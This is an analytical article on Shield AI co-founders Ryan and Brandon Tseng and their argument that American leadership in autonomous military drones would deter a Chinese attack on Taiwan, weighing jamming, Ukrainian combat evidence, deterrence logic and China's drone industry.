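# Ryan Tseng on US-China competition and deterrence through military AI

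## Ryan Tseng, Shield AI and the argument about China

Ryan Tseng is an American engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Shield AI in 2015 and was its chief executive until May 2025. The company, based in San Diego, makes software that flies military drones and aircraft without a human pilot on board or on the ground. Shield AI calls the software an AI pilot and sells it as Hivemind, for its own aircraft and for other makers' vehicles. It also builds the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off and lands vertically.

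Ryan Tseng is associated with the argument that the United States must lead in military autonomy to deter China from going to war, above all over Taiwan. Military autonomy means machines that can navigate, decide and carry out a task without continuous human direction. Tseng has made parts of this argument in general terms, but most of the explicit statements about China come from his brother and co-founder Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL officer. The brothers share a surname, a company and, recently, a job title, so it is easy to credit one with the other's words.

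### From wireless charging to military drones

Ryan Tseng worked in wireless charging before he moved into defence. He has a degree in electrical engineering from the University of Florida and an MBA from MIT, according to *Ryan Tseng*, a speaker biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). Straight after his first degree he started WiPower, a wireless-charging company, and sold it to the chipmaker Qualcomm, where he ran the wireless-charging group for about four years. The McCain Institute's speaker page, also titled *Ryan Tseng*, credits him with more than 20 patents.

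Ryan Tseng describes what came next in *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), an interview transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Brandon Tseng wanted to bring the technology of self-driving cars to soldiers. Ryan Tseng thought this was an amazing mission but "a dumb business", and told him to talk to a hundred strangers about the problem. Ryan had nothing else to do at the time, so he went along. He was shocked to learn that when troops clear a building, somebody has to go through the door first without knowing who is behind it. Their first product was a small quadcopter that could go in instead.

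GPS and radio links are unreliable inside concrete buildings and caves, so the quadcopter had to navigate on its own. Ryan Tseng described such places as a small version of a battlefield under electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of radio signals, including satellite navigation, that weapons and drones depend on. Shield AI was working on flight without GPS years before the war in Ukraine drew wide attention to the subject.

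Shield AI was slow to attract investors. The brothers and the third founder, Andrew Reiter, turned down a first offer of $5 million because it required them to give up military work, and waited another year for $800,000. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) then led a larger round in 2017. Shield AI later bought the maker of the V-BAT and Heron Systems, whose software had beaten human fighter pilots in simulated dogfights. (Ryan Tseng dated both purchases to 2020; Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, dates the V-BAT deal to 2021.) The company's AI pilot flew a real F-16 in 2022. The first V-BATs it sent to Ukraine failed under jamming, but a reworked version succeeded there in 2024.

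### Two presidents and a shorter name

Gary Steele, who had previously run the software company Splunk, became chief executive on 13 May 2025. When Shield AI (2025) announced the change that March, it gave Ryan Tseng the title of co-founder and president and the job of dealing with senior policy and defence leaders in the United States and abroad. But Brandon Tseng was already president, as Breaking Defense (2025) noted. By December 2025 Mathews described Ryan Tseng as chief strategy officer, in charge of corporate development and acquisitions, and Brandon Tseng as president. In June 2026 the trade journalist Steve Trimble interviewed "company President Ryan Tseng", but two months later another publication called Brandon Tseng co-founder and president.

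The most likely explanation is that both men hold the title of president and that Ryan Tseng is also chief strategy officer. Ryan Tseng handles strategy and acquisitions, while Brandon Tseng, who works from Washington, handles growth, customers and investors.

The company's name has also shifted. It called itself "Shield" in its release of 5 November 2026, *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (Shield AI, 2026). *Shield agrees $5.3bn acquisition of radar maker Echodyne* (Singsit, 2026) also uses the shorter name, while *Shield AI to buy Bill Gates-backed radar maker Echodyne in $5.3B deal* (Bishop and Cook, 2026) uses the longer one in its headline. It is unclear whether this is a change of brand or of legal name.

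### What the company stands to gain

Shield AI sells what Tseng argues the country needs. Investors valued the company at $2.3 billion in June 2022, according to GovCon Wire's *Shield AI Secures $165M in Series E Funding Round* (2022). Its valuation rose to $5.3 billion in March 2025 and $28.8 billion in November 2026, when it agreed to pay up to $5.3 billion for Echodyne, a supplier of radars that detect and track drones.

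Mathews reported revenue of about $300 million for 2025, some $100 million short of the company's target. The November valuation is about 96 times that revenue. Although revenue has presumably grown since, most of the valuation is a bet that governments will buy autonomy on a far larger scale than they do now, and the bet pays off if Washington and its allies accept the argument about China. The brothers remain significant shareholders, and part of the job Ryan Tseng took on in 2025 was talking to the officials who would have to be persuaded. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to want outside evidence for any performance figure that comes from the company.

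### Why Taiwan is the central case

The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan, though it has never governed the island, and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Blanchard (2026), in *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict*, reported that the Taiwanese government believes the threat has grown. An invasion would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and land an army on a coast with few good beaches. Ships crossing the strait are slow and hard to hide, so many proposals for defending Taiwan focus on finding and hitting them.

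The United States has not promised to fight for Taiwan. It ended its defence treaty with the island when it recognised Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits it only to supply Taiwan with arms for its defence and to maintain America's own capacity to resist the use of force against the island. Successive governments have declined to say what they would do in a war, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said the policy had not changed.

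Strategists distinguish two ways of deterring such an attack. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack would fail, for instance because the landing fleet would never reach the beach. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm that outweighs what the attacker would gain, such as sanctions, a cut in China's oil imports or strikes on the mainland. Punishment depends heavily on Beijing believing that Washington would carry out the threat and accept the retaliation. Denial depends less on American resolve, at least where Taiwan already has the weapons. The "hornet's nest" of drones that an American diplomat recommended to Taiwan, according to Blanchard, is a form of denial, and the case for autonomous drones is also most plausible as an argument for denial.

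### What Ryan Tseng has said, and where

His public statements with a bearing on the subject are few:

- In May 2018 he joined a podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in his company. Allen, Lemmon and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomy in Service*, dealt mainly with protecting soldiers in cities, and also with how AI shifts power between countries. The other speakers were Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, Gayle Tzemach Lemmon of Shield AI and the host, Hanne Winarsky.
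- On 9 October 2023, when Shield AI (2023) launched software that lets several V-BATs work as a team, he called intelligent, swarming aircraft the key to air dominance and, more importantly, to deterrence.
- On 29 December 2023, as Shield AI (2023) announced new funding, he said AI pilots were becoming a conventional deterrent in the same class as aircraft carriers and guided-missile submarines.
- In April 2025 Andreessen Horowitz published a panel from its American Dynamism Summit. Ryan Tseng, Bry and Cronin (2025), in *The Future of Drone Warfare*, brought him together with Adam Bry, who runs the drone maker Skydio, and Matt Cronin, the firm's national security adviser. The firm's summary lists competition with China, America's lag in drone production and deterrence among the topics. Those are the firm's words, though, and do not show which speaker said what.
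- On 9 June 2025 he gave the CSIS interview, with Gregory Allen as host.
- In December 2025 he spoke to Mathews, of *Fortune*, about the company's business and his change of role.
- In June 2026, at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris, he talked to Trimble about jamming and precision weapons for Trimble's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. China did not come up.

The McCain Institute's Sedona Forum and an AIAA conference have also listed him as a speaker, but neither organisation's speaker page includes any of his remarks.

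The CSIS interview is the longest of these, and in it Ryan Tseng never mentions China or Taiwan. Allen does so three times. He first suggests that China would bring formidable electronic warfare to a fight over the Taiwan Strait, then moves on to American losses against the Houthis in Yemen, and Ryan Tseng responds by discussing air defences. Later Allen remarks that a naval war with China would differ from the ground war in Ukraine, and Ryan Tseng replies, "Yeah. Yeah." The third time, Allen asks about Chinese drone displays at the Lunar New Year, and Ryan Tseng says that such preprogrammed shows are far easier with GPS than without it. He may avoid naming China out of discretion, since his job includes dealing with foreign governments, or he may see jamming as an engineering problem that is much the same everywhere.

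Brandon Tseng speaks openly about China and Taiwan. In *Tesla shows us the risks when dominant incumbents fail to be bold*, Tseng (2021) compared China's military to Tesla for its speed and sense of purpose. In 2023 he told a Senate forum that China was "running fast" with AI for national security. He spoke for Shield AI (2026) when it announced work with Taiwan's state weapons developer. He has also discussed Taiwan's defences in the German Marshall Fund's *Developing Taiwan’s Drone Ecosystem*, and China's military advances in Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*. His family has a tie to Taiwan as well; the Taiwanese daily 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *台裔前「海豹」軍官曾國光創Shield AI 盼自主能力轉化戰略嚇阻* (2026), described him as Taiwanese-American.

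### The argument in four premises

Pieced together from both men's statements, the argument looks like this:

1. Any war with China would involve heavy jamming.
2. Only autonomous systems in large numbers would work in those conditions.
3. Beijing would hold back if it saw that they worked.
4. The United States can get there first, and must.

When discussing jamming, Ryan Tseng comes close to making an argument about China but does not mention the country. He told Allen that equipment that fails in Ukraine will probably fail anywhere else. He told Trimble that the success rate of GPS-guided munitions under jamming had fallen below 5%, while that of the best autonomous weapons was above 75%; both figures are the company's own. He also agreed with those who warn against applying the lessons of Ukraine wholesale to other theatres, a caution that matters if the other theatre is at sea. Brandon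 Tseng (2026) applies the point to China directly in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, saying that too much of what Taiwan buys will fail when China turns off GPS and communications. Attributing that view to Ryan Tseng requires an inference, though a small one.

The claim about numbers rests on what soldiers call mass, the advantage of having very many weapons or vehicles. Both brothers hold some version of it. Ryan Tseng said in October 2023 that human pilots are too few, and rules-based software too dumb, for true swarms, meaning groups of drones that coordinate with one another. At CSIS he described the end state as very capable AI on every vehicle and weapon in the arsenal. But he was less enthusiastic about mass alone, because Ukraine was making well over a million and a half drones a year and the front lines hardly moved. Allen objected that the drones had surely had an effect, since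 Ukraine had not fallen, and Ryan Tseng called that fair. He thought the missing element was knowledge of where to send the drones, which a V-BAT is built to supply. He therefore said nothing as strong as the "only" in the second premise. Brandon Tseng comes closer to it, since he expects weapons that need GPS or a live link to an operator to become useless hardware.

Both Ryan and Brandon Tseng have said outright that such systems deter. In comparing them with carriers and submarines, Ryan Tseng does not name a country to be deterred or say whether they would deter by denial or by punishment. Brandon Tseng went further, telling the Senate forum that AI pilots at scale could deter as nothing has since nuclear weapons. In an October 2023 funding announcement (Shield AI, 2023), he called "intelligent, affordable mass" the most important non-nuclear deterrent of the next 30 years. None of these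 statements explains how Beijing would come to believe in the capability, so the third premise, as worded here, is an inference for both men. That premise is also harder to establish than the comparison with carriers suggests, because a navy can sail a carrier past a rival's coast, but software is difficult to display. A display good enough to convince the rival may also help it find a countermeasure.

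Brandon Tseng is the brother who focuses on the race with China. Ryan Tseng has called autonomy foundational to America's future and complained that changing flight software in some American programmes can take most of a year when it should take 24 hours, but he was comparing the Pentagon with Ukraine. Brandon Tseng has warned since 2021 about how fast China moves. By August 2026 he was saying that the United States cannot match Chinese production alone and can hope to win only by relying on the factories of its allies and partners as well. In 2015 he expected autonomous systems to be everywhere in defence by 2035. He now says 2040 to 2045, because the Pentagon and investors took longer to act than he had thought.

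## Whether autonomous drones would deter an attack on Taiwan

Ryan Tseng made his clearest claim about deterrence in an October 2023 Shield AI release, where he said that "intelligent, swarming aircraft" are the key to it. He also said that the technology was ready and that teams of V-BATs would be on the battlefield in 2024. The teaming software could fly four aircraft together at its launch, according to Breaking Defense, and the company planned to double that number every year.

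By June 2025 Tseng was more cautious. He said at CSIS that very little equipment in service had fully ended its dependence on GPS, and that much of the effort people expected to go into swarms was going into a substitute for GPS. V-BATs had reached the Ukrainian front in 2024, but the missions he described were reconnaissance flights by single aircraft.

Brandon Tseng (2023) made a stronger claim in written evidence to senators, *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*, predicting that AI-piloted systems would be "the greatest military deterrent of our generation". In *Defense Department Must Invest in the Right Kind of AI*, Brandon Tseng (2021) had argued that only some kinds of AI deter. He wrote that a drone that steers by GPS and needs a constant link to its operator would be "cannon-fodder" against an enemy with advanced electronic warfare, and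 he wanted the Pentagon to end its drones' dependence on both by the end of 2023. He was still making much the same complaint in August 2026.

His comparison with nuclear weapons in the same statement is poor. A few nuclear weapons can destroy a few cities, so an attacker has to fear even a small chance that some get through. Drones that hunt ships deter only if enough get through to stop a landing, and the attacker can hope to jam them, shoot them down or outlast them.

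### Why jamming stops most drones

A typical military drone relies on GPS signals for its position and on a radio link that brings it commands from its operator and sends video back. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signal is fainter than background noise when it reaches the ground, so a cheap transmitter can drown it out over a wide area. Ryan Tseng said that people turn microwave ovens inside out and blast them at the sky. A more sophisticated jammer imitates the satellites' signal, which makes the drone compute a false position. Jamming the operator's link leaves a remotely piloted drone with nobody flying it.

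An aircraft can estimate its own movement from accelerometers and gyroscopes, but small errors grow quickly. A constant accelerometer error *a* produces a position error of about ½*at*² after time *t*. An error of one-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity puts the drone about 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes and 7 kilometres off after twenty. The software therefore needs references outside the aircraft to correct its estimate. One method compares a camera's view of the ground with a stored map. Ryan Tseng also listed thermal cameras, star cameras, radio signals and magnetometers, which measure the Earth's magnetic field. The software combines these into one position estimate. A drone cut off from its operator also has the separate and harder task of finding and recognising its target by itself.

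This is a good case for autonomy, but it doesn't rule out other ways to operate under jamming. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) discusses Ukrainian drones that unreel a cable as they fly, which leaves no radio link to jam. Feldstein, who studies military technology at the Carnegie Endowment, put the number of AI-enabled drones in the war at about 10,000 out of some 2.4 million, or less than 0.5%. Human operators fly most of the others.

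Cost is a large part of the reason. Feldstein said a small attack drone costs about $400, and an AI targeting kit that works reasonably well adds about $500. The kit lowers the cost per hit only if it more than doubles the hit rate, and Feldstein thought that in many cases it did not yet do so.

Taiwan could not rely on cable-guided drones for long-range attacks, because the cables run to a few tens of kilometres and would not reach across the strait. Brandon Tseng said Ukraine's home-built tactical drones have a useful range of roughly 30 kilometres, enough to cover Taiwan's beaches and inshore waters but not the ports where an invasion fleet would load. The second premise, that only autonomous systems would work, is therefore much stronger for long-range weapons than for short-range ones.

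### The V-BAT's record in Ukraine

The company's chief technology officer told Mathews that the V-BATs that failed in Ukraine early in the full-scale war did not have Hivemind, and adding it took about eight months.

The first attempt with the new version, in 2024, also went wrong. Ukraine runs its own jammers to defend against Russian attack, and Ukrainian officers had told Shield AI roughly the altitude at which the jamming would begin. The engineers designed the V-BAT to take off using GPS and switch to its other navigation at 200 feet (about 60 metres), but it lost the GPS signal at about two feet and flew off in the wrong direction. Ukrainians and Shield AI staff chased it with a laptop, found it circling 60 kilometres away and brought it down. The team changed the software within 24 hours. The V-BAT then located a Russian air-defence system, which Ryan Tseng valued at about $100 million,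 and Ukrainian forces destroyed it. By June 2025, he said, V-BATs had flown more than 170 sorties in Ukraine without GPS at any point.

Mathews saw Ukrainian documents that support part of this account. They record two successful tests in the summer of 2024, a two-day trial against seven jammers and the mission against the air-defence system. The later totals come from the company, which told Mathews that V-BATs had carried out more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets. That is hard to reconcile with 170 sorties by June of that year, unless a mission usually takes several sorties or many of the flights took place in 2024. One mission in April 2025 did last two days and found two Russian headquarters used by drone pilots, about 80 kilometres behind the front.

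Shield AI's operation in Ukraine is small. The company sent more than 16 V-BATs, most of them bought by European allies, while Feldstein expected Ukraine to make about 4.5 million drones in a year. The V-BAT's record there is good evidence that a million-dollar aircraft can navigate and find targets under very heavy jamming, but weak evidence about swarms or large numbers of cheap drones.

The figure of 75% or more that Ryan Tseng gave Trimble in June 2026 is for a different product, munitions that use Hivemind to reach their targets in real conflicts. It would be far more impressive if it were based on every weapon launched rather than only those that reached the target area. Russia has claimed a similar rate, 77.7%, for its Lancet attack drone, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College. The Lancet's makers worked under sanctions and used smuggled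 Western parts, including Nvidia computing modules. Both Tseng and Russia have an interest in claiming a high rate, but if both figures are roughly right, the United States is not the only country whose weapons achieve one.

### Performance, assurance and speed

Ryan Tseng considers the 24-hour repair the most important part of the Ukrainian story. He told CSIS that autonomy has three requirements: the system must perform its mission well, there must be assurance that it is airworthy and secure against hacking, and developers must deliver both quickly, with a target of 24 hours for a complete cycle.

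Software changes in some American programmes can take most of a year, which Ryan Tseng attributed to how little risk the programmes accept. He conceded that crashing an aircraft is a very big deal. But he knew of nobody in the industry who rehearses taking a software change into combat within a day or two, and he doubted that a force that had never done it could suddenly start in a war.

Brandon Tseng says that Shield AI needed three years to get its AI pilot flying on the F-16 and 120 days on a jet-powered drone, and that two engineers can now do it on a one-way attack drone in under two weeks. Officials still have reasons to be cautious. In 2024 a V-BAT tipped over during a US Navy test, and a serviceman who grabbed at it lost the tips of three fingers in the propeller. Navy investigators found fault with the company's emergency instructions and training. The V-BAT stayed on the ground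 for two weeks during the investigation, and Ryan Tseng told Mathews that many customers delayed purchases.

Deterrence also depends on how quickly a drone's software can be changed. The ability to keep changing it matters as much as the drone itself, because if an enemy finds a new way to jam the drone, it may be useless until the software is updated. Shield AI's engineers in Ukraine could drive after their aircraft with a laptop, but on Taiwan they would have to be on the island already, probably under missile attack and perhaps with its undersea cables cut.

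### From a land front to a sea crossing

Ryan Tseng's own technology would be less effective in a naval war with China than in a land war like Ukraine's. He told CSIS that matching camera images to a map fails on cloudy days, at night and over the ocean, and estimated that it works in only one of about eight main conditions. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour would take nearly an hour and a half to cross the strait, long enough for navigation errors to grow. It would have to correct them using the stars, the Earth's magnetic field, radio signals or a view of the coast.

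Ships, however, are easier to find than vehicles in a wood, because they are large, slow and metallic, and the sea offers little cover. A drone within a few kilometres of a ship has a fair chance of detecting it with radar or an infrared camera. Identifying the right ship to attack is harder, because China requires builders to make civilian vessels suitable for military use. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* counts at least 63 vehicle ferries available to Chinese forces by 2019. Brandon Tseng told the Senate forum that an American anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, fielded in the 1980s, was arguably the first fully autonomous weapon in service, and cited it as a technology that people learned to trust. But the US Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without firing it in combat, and one persistent worry was that it might hit the wrong ship.

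The fighting in the Black Sea is a closer parallel to an attack on Taiwan than the trench warfare in Ukraine. Ukraine has almost no navy, but it used missiles and uncrewed boats to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. Operators steered most of those boats over satellite links, which China would presumably attack. Taiwan could rely on this method only if software could take over when the links failed. Shield AI's demonstration on a Taiwanese boat is an early step towards that.

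Brandon Tseng also expects China to destroy Taiwan's few runways on the first day of an attack. He proposes the X-BAT, a jet that Shield AI is designing to take off vertically from a ship, an island or a patch of bare ground. The Washington Times quoted him calling airpower without runways "the holy grail of deterrence". The political scientist Daryl Press supports the concern about airfields. He argued on The International Security Podcast that China can use force effectively against Taiwan only if it suppresses American air power in the region, chiefly by hitting aircraft on the ground. It is much less certain that the X-BAT would solve this problem. In December 2025 Shield AI was aiming for a first flight in 2026 and production in 2029.

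### Large numbers and the defences against them

The case for building large numbers of autonomous weapons starts from a shortage of American munitions. The Belfer Center cites wargames in which the United States loses dozens of ships and runs out of long-range munitions within the first week of a war over Taiwan. One of the main American anti-ship missiles costs about $3 million and takes two years to make. Cheaper autonomous weapons could fill part of the gap and force China to spread its defences.

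Ryan Tseng doubted the value of large numbers of drones because Ukraine's had not moved the front. Allen replied that Ukraine had not fallen, which matters more for Taiwan, since a country seeking deterrence by denial does not need to advance. Feldstein credited drones with letting a smaller army hold a very long front, and noted that Russia spent 14 months circling one city in the Donetsk region before capturing it. An amphibious invasion that moved at that pace would almost certainly fail. But the stalemate in Ukraine arose between two sides with similar numbers of drones, and Feldstein declined to predict that it would last. He thought autonomy might eventually change the balance between attack and defence.

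Defences against drones are also improving. The Belfer Center judged that drones had become less effective in Ukraine since the late summer of 2024 because of jamming and other countermeasures. It expects China to add anti-aircraft guns, lasers and high-power microwaves, which can destroy even small drones. Autonomy does not protect a drone from these weapons, and Feldstein says that engineers are already looking for ways to make targeting software lock on to the wrong object. The British company Cambridge Aerospace claims that its interceptor drone is 70% effective (Rozouvan, 2026, *Cambridge Aerospace says Skyhammer turbojet interceptor UAV 70% effective*). Shield AI also works on drone defence, and in June 2026 it announced tests of Hivemind on the Hornet, an interceptor that the firm Destinus built to stop attack drones and swarms (Shield AI, 2026).

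By a rough calculation, if 75% of weapons hit when nobody shoots at them, each hit takes 1.3 weapons on average. If interceptors stop 70% of the weapons first, only 22.5% hit, and each hit takes more than four. At 90% interception, it takes about 13. These figures are not forecasts, because neither company tested its product against the other's. Better defences strengthen the argument for large numbers of weapons, but they also make it much more expensive to have enough.

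### What Beijing would have to believe

The third premise is about the attacker's beliefs, which an invented example helps to separate from the engineering. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if it wins, loses 12 if it fails and gets nothing if it doesn't attack. If it believes its chance of winning is *p*, the expected value of attacking is 10*p* − 12(1 − *p*), or 22*p* − 12. At a 60% chance this is +1.2, so the attack looks worthwhile, while at 40% it is −3.2. The attacker breaks even at about 55%.

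Now suppose the defender installs software that actually cuts the attacker's chance of winning from 60% to 40%. An attacker that has not heard of the software, or does not believe it works, still calculates +1.2 and attacks, so the software has not deterred the war, though it may help the defender win it.

The attacker can be deterred without being certain that the software works. In this example, it does not attack if it thinks the software has a better than 27% chance of working as described, because its estimated chance of winning then falls below the break-even point. This favours the Tsengs' argument, but the result depends on how much the attacker values victory. If victory is worth 20 instead of 10, attacking with a 40% chance of winning has a value of +0.8, so the attacker goes ahead even if it is certain the software works. Beijing may well value Taiwan that highly.

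There is a little evidence about what Beijing notices. Oriana Skylar Mastro, a Stanford scholar of China's military, told a conference in September 2026 that she had asked analysts and senior figures in China whether Taiwan's stronger defences had made Beijing more wary. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that their answers generally amounted to "We're not paying attention to that." Mastro concluded that people in Washington were the main ones noticing Taiwan's build-up. She was talking about Taiwan's own preparations, not American drones, and Chinese officials have an obvious reason to sound unimpressed. Even so, software would be harder for Beijing to notice than weapons.

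In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary behind it, wanted China's leaders to wake up every day and conclude that "today is not the day" for aggression. But the Pentagon kept many of the systems and its plans for using them secret, so China's leaders have to guess at both.

Combat is one way to reveal a capability. In April 2025 Russia struck a hangar in Kyiv that Shield AI's staff had left about two weeks earlier. The company's head of Ukrainian operations told Mathews that he had moved them after hearing that the Russians were very aware of a new capability on the battlefield. Chinese officers can study the same war, and V-BATs that work under Russian jamming are likely to impress them more than a press release would.

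Drones would be only one part of Beijing's calculation. Halem (2025) writes in the *Texas National Security Review* that the best public wargames suggest the United States would probably win a large war with China today, though at significant cost and by a narrowing margin. If Chinese planners agree, autonomous weapons would reinforce an existing deterrent. Their effect also depends on who holds them. Mastro sees no situation in which Taiwan could defend itself without direct American intervention, and Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* argues that China's build-up has dramatically raised the costs and risks of such intervention. Drones held by American forces would therefore deter Beijing only to the extent that it expects the United States to intervene.

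### Blockades and escalation

The argument applies best to an invasion, but the Belfer Center thinks a blockade is more likely. China could send coast guard ships to inspect cargo bound for Taiwan, call the operation customs enforcement and avoid firing a shot. It could also end the operation if it went badly. In the invented example, this might reduce the attacker's loss in a failed attempt from 12 to 2, and the attacker would then go ahead at any chance of success above 17%.

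Weapons built to sink a landing fleet are of little use against customs inspectors. The Belfer Center expects an American president to refuse to let fully autonomous weapons decide when to fire in such a crisis, and to use drones instead for surveillance or to lay advanced mines. A V-BAT could do the surveillance, but China might not mind being watched.

A government could try to use autonomous weapons as a tripwire by giving them standing orders to attack Chinese vessels that enter Taiwanese waters. The Belfer Center doubts that Washington could convince Beijing that such orders existed, and expects China would test them gradually. If the orders did exist, a software error could start the war. Pentagon policy requires systems that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When jamming has cut the link to a weapon, commanders have to exercise that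 judgment before launch, using information that may be hours old by the time the weapon finds a target.

There has been little public testing of this danger. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This was a single game with imagined weapons, so it shows how such a crisis could escalate but not how likely that is. A more recent Mitchell Institute wargame, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, instead examined how uncrewed aircraft could make American air forces more lethal and better able to survive against China.

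Fully autonomous weapons raise the most serious worries, but they are also the furthest from ready. The Belfer Center, whose chronology runs to December 2024, judged that those suitable for defending Taiwan were at least five years away, or about 2030 at the earliest. Until then, most available systems will need a person to choose their targets, and those that need a live link to that person will remain vulnerable to jamming.

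## Whether China is ahead, and what an American lead would mean

The fourth premise is that the United States can and must lead in military AI. A country can lead in military drones by building the most, by giving them the best autonomy, or by getting new capabilities to its forces fastest. China is far ahead on numbers. The United States is probably ahead on autonomy, although there is little public evidence about Chinese software. The American record on speed is mixed, and the Chinese record is mostly hidden.

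### Numbers

China's lead in drone numbers begins in the civilian market. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, puts the Chinese company DJI's share of the global commercial market for small drones at 76%. It also judges that American and European producers lack the capacity to make high-capability drones in the thousands, let alone the tens of thousands that a long, intense war would use up. In *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025) expect that if China attacked Taiwan, it would use drones on a scale never seen before, and that its factories would be a huge advantage in a long war.

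Commercial market share doesn't measure how many weapons a country has, since the typical DJI product is a small quadcopter that flies for less than an hour and could not carry a useful warhead across the Taiwan Strait. But the motors, cameras, batteries and assembly skills that go into it are also useful for making military drones. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, considers China far ahead of everyone else in making batteries. A better battery lets a drone fly farther or carry more. It also helps with autonomy, because a drone without a communications link has to do all its computing on board, which takes power. The Belfer Center lists energy use among the main technical obstacles to fully autonomous weapons.

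American drones are expensive as well as scarce. According to AFA's *Drones in Ukraine* (2025), a transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association conference panel, the US Army planned to buy 11,000 reconnaissance quadcopters at about $20,000 each, while Ukraine made similar ones for a twentieth of the price. The American camera cost $4,000 and the Ukrainian one $150. Ryan Tseng, a panellist, replied that producing in volume is one of the most powerful ways to lower manufacturing costs. He pointed to the Starlink satellite terminal, which sells for about $300 even though it steers a radio beam much as a costly military radar does. He was convinced that the United States could compete on price "when the volumes are there", and he wanted industry and government to cut the overhead that Pentagon programmes add.

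It is unclear where the volume would come from. DJI sells to photographers, farmers and surveyors worldwide. An American maker of military drones depends mainly on the Pentagon, which has little reason to order in bulk while each drone costs $20,000. The Andreessen Horowitz summary of the panel with Ryan Tseng and colleagues listed "how to catch up" in production as a topic. It also stressed who writes the software and who deploys it first, where Tseng sees America's opportunity.

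### Software in place of factories

At the AFA panel, Ryan Tseng said jamming had at one time defeated about 90% of the drones in Ukraine, and that the right software could have cut losses by a factor of ten. A military could therefore either build a factory to make ten times more drones or update its software. He granted that software would not always be the better investment and said the current focus on mass made a lot of sense.

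Tseng's comparison is about right for the case he chose. If jamming stops 90 of every 100 drones, 10 get through. If software cuts the losses to 9, 91 get through, and matching that without the software would take 910 drones. But the benefit shrinks quickly as jamming gets weaker. If jamming stops only half the drones, the same tenfold cut in losses raises the number that get through from 50 to 95, slightly fewer than the 100 that would get through if a second factory of the same size doubled production.

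The benefit also lasts only until the enemy has equally good software. Suppose China launches 1,000 drones of the old kind and the United States launches 100 of the new kind. About 100 Chinese drones and 91 American ones get through, so better software nearly makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in numbers. If China gets similar software, 910 of its drones get through, while the American figure stays at 91.

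The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how long an American lead might last. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) described the United States as betting that it can out-innovate China and use drones to defeat an invasion of Taiwan. It called Ukraine a cautionary tale, because the Ukrainians kept pioneering new approaches to drone warfare and the Russians rapidly adapted. China has a much larger industry than Russia to help it adapt.

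### Light shows and swarms

Videos of Chinese drone displays have persuaded some viewers that China already has military swarms. At CSIS, Gregory Allen raised the Lunar New Year shows, and Ryan Tseng answered that "you either have GPS or you don't", and that GPS makes a scripted display of 10,000 drones much easier.

Allen then explained how a drone display differs from combat. In a display, each drone gets its position from GPS and follows a script, such as up ten feet, right ten feet, back three. On a battlefield, a hundred drones might be unable to communicate and would still have to work as a team by observing each other and their surroundings. Ryan Tseng agreed that Shield AI was trying to move from the first to the second. He said that the technology was possible and that his company was "doing it", but he distinguished this from what forces had deployed.

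A scripted light show is evidence that somebody can build, charge and launch 10,000 working drones, which is impressive, but it is almost no evidence of how the drones would behave under jamming.

Since then China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned defence manufacturer, has claimed to have crossed the gap. It says that one person can control a swarm of 96 of its drones. In a 2026 state television video, its engineers said that the drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford thinks that similar claims by Chinese civilian firms add some credibility, but they don't add much because they are also company claims, not test results. The video is also a display made for state television, though it is more relevant than a drone light show.

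Most of Hosford's other examples come from product literature and trade exhibitions. A small firm, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a vision module that lets a quadcopter recognise targets by itself. Other products include a data link with a range of 100 kilometres and a radar-absorbing coating whose maker cites a Chinese patent. Few civilian drone owners need to hide from radar, so the makers presumably hope to sell to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. But a company can patent a product that does not work and exhibit one that the PLA has not bought. The same caution applies to the CH-7 drone and the Hurricane-3000 microwave weapon, which both appeared at an airshow in Guangdong in November 2024.

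Brandon Tseng told Masters of Scale in 2026 that it is "really hard to tell" where China stands, because it deliberately keeps its work opaque, but that the United States still leads in AI, autonomy and software. Defence contractors benefit from alarm about China, which makes his view that America is ahead somewhat more credible, but the claim also promotes his own product. The better evidence is that American AI pilots have flown a real fighter jet and that V-BATs have worked in combat.

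Even so, experience against Russian jammers does not prepare software to recognise a Chinese warship. The Belfer Center says that the limited intelligence from PLA exercises is not enough to train autonomous weapons for a large war over Taiwan, so developers will have to rely partly on synthetic data (computer-generated scenes). Software trained on such scenes may fail in ways that nobody discovers until the war starts.

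### Who fields new systems faster

In December 2021, Brandon Tseng compared China's military to Netflix, Amazon and Tesla, and America's to Blockbuster, Barnes & Noble and General Motors. His main evidence was China's hypersonic missile tests. He complained that the United States kept putting most of its resources into "antiquated aircraft carriers, tanks and helicopters".

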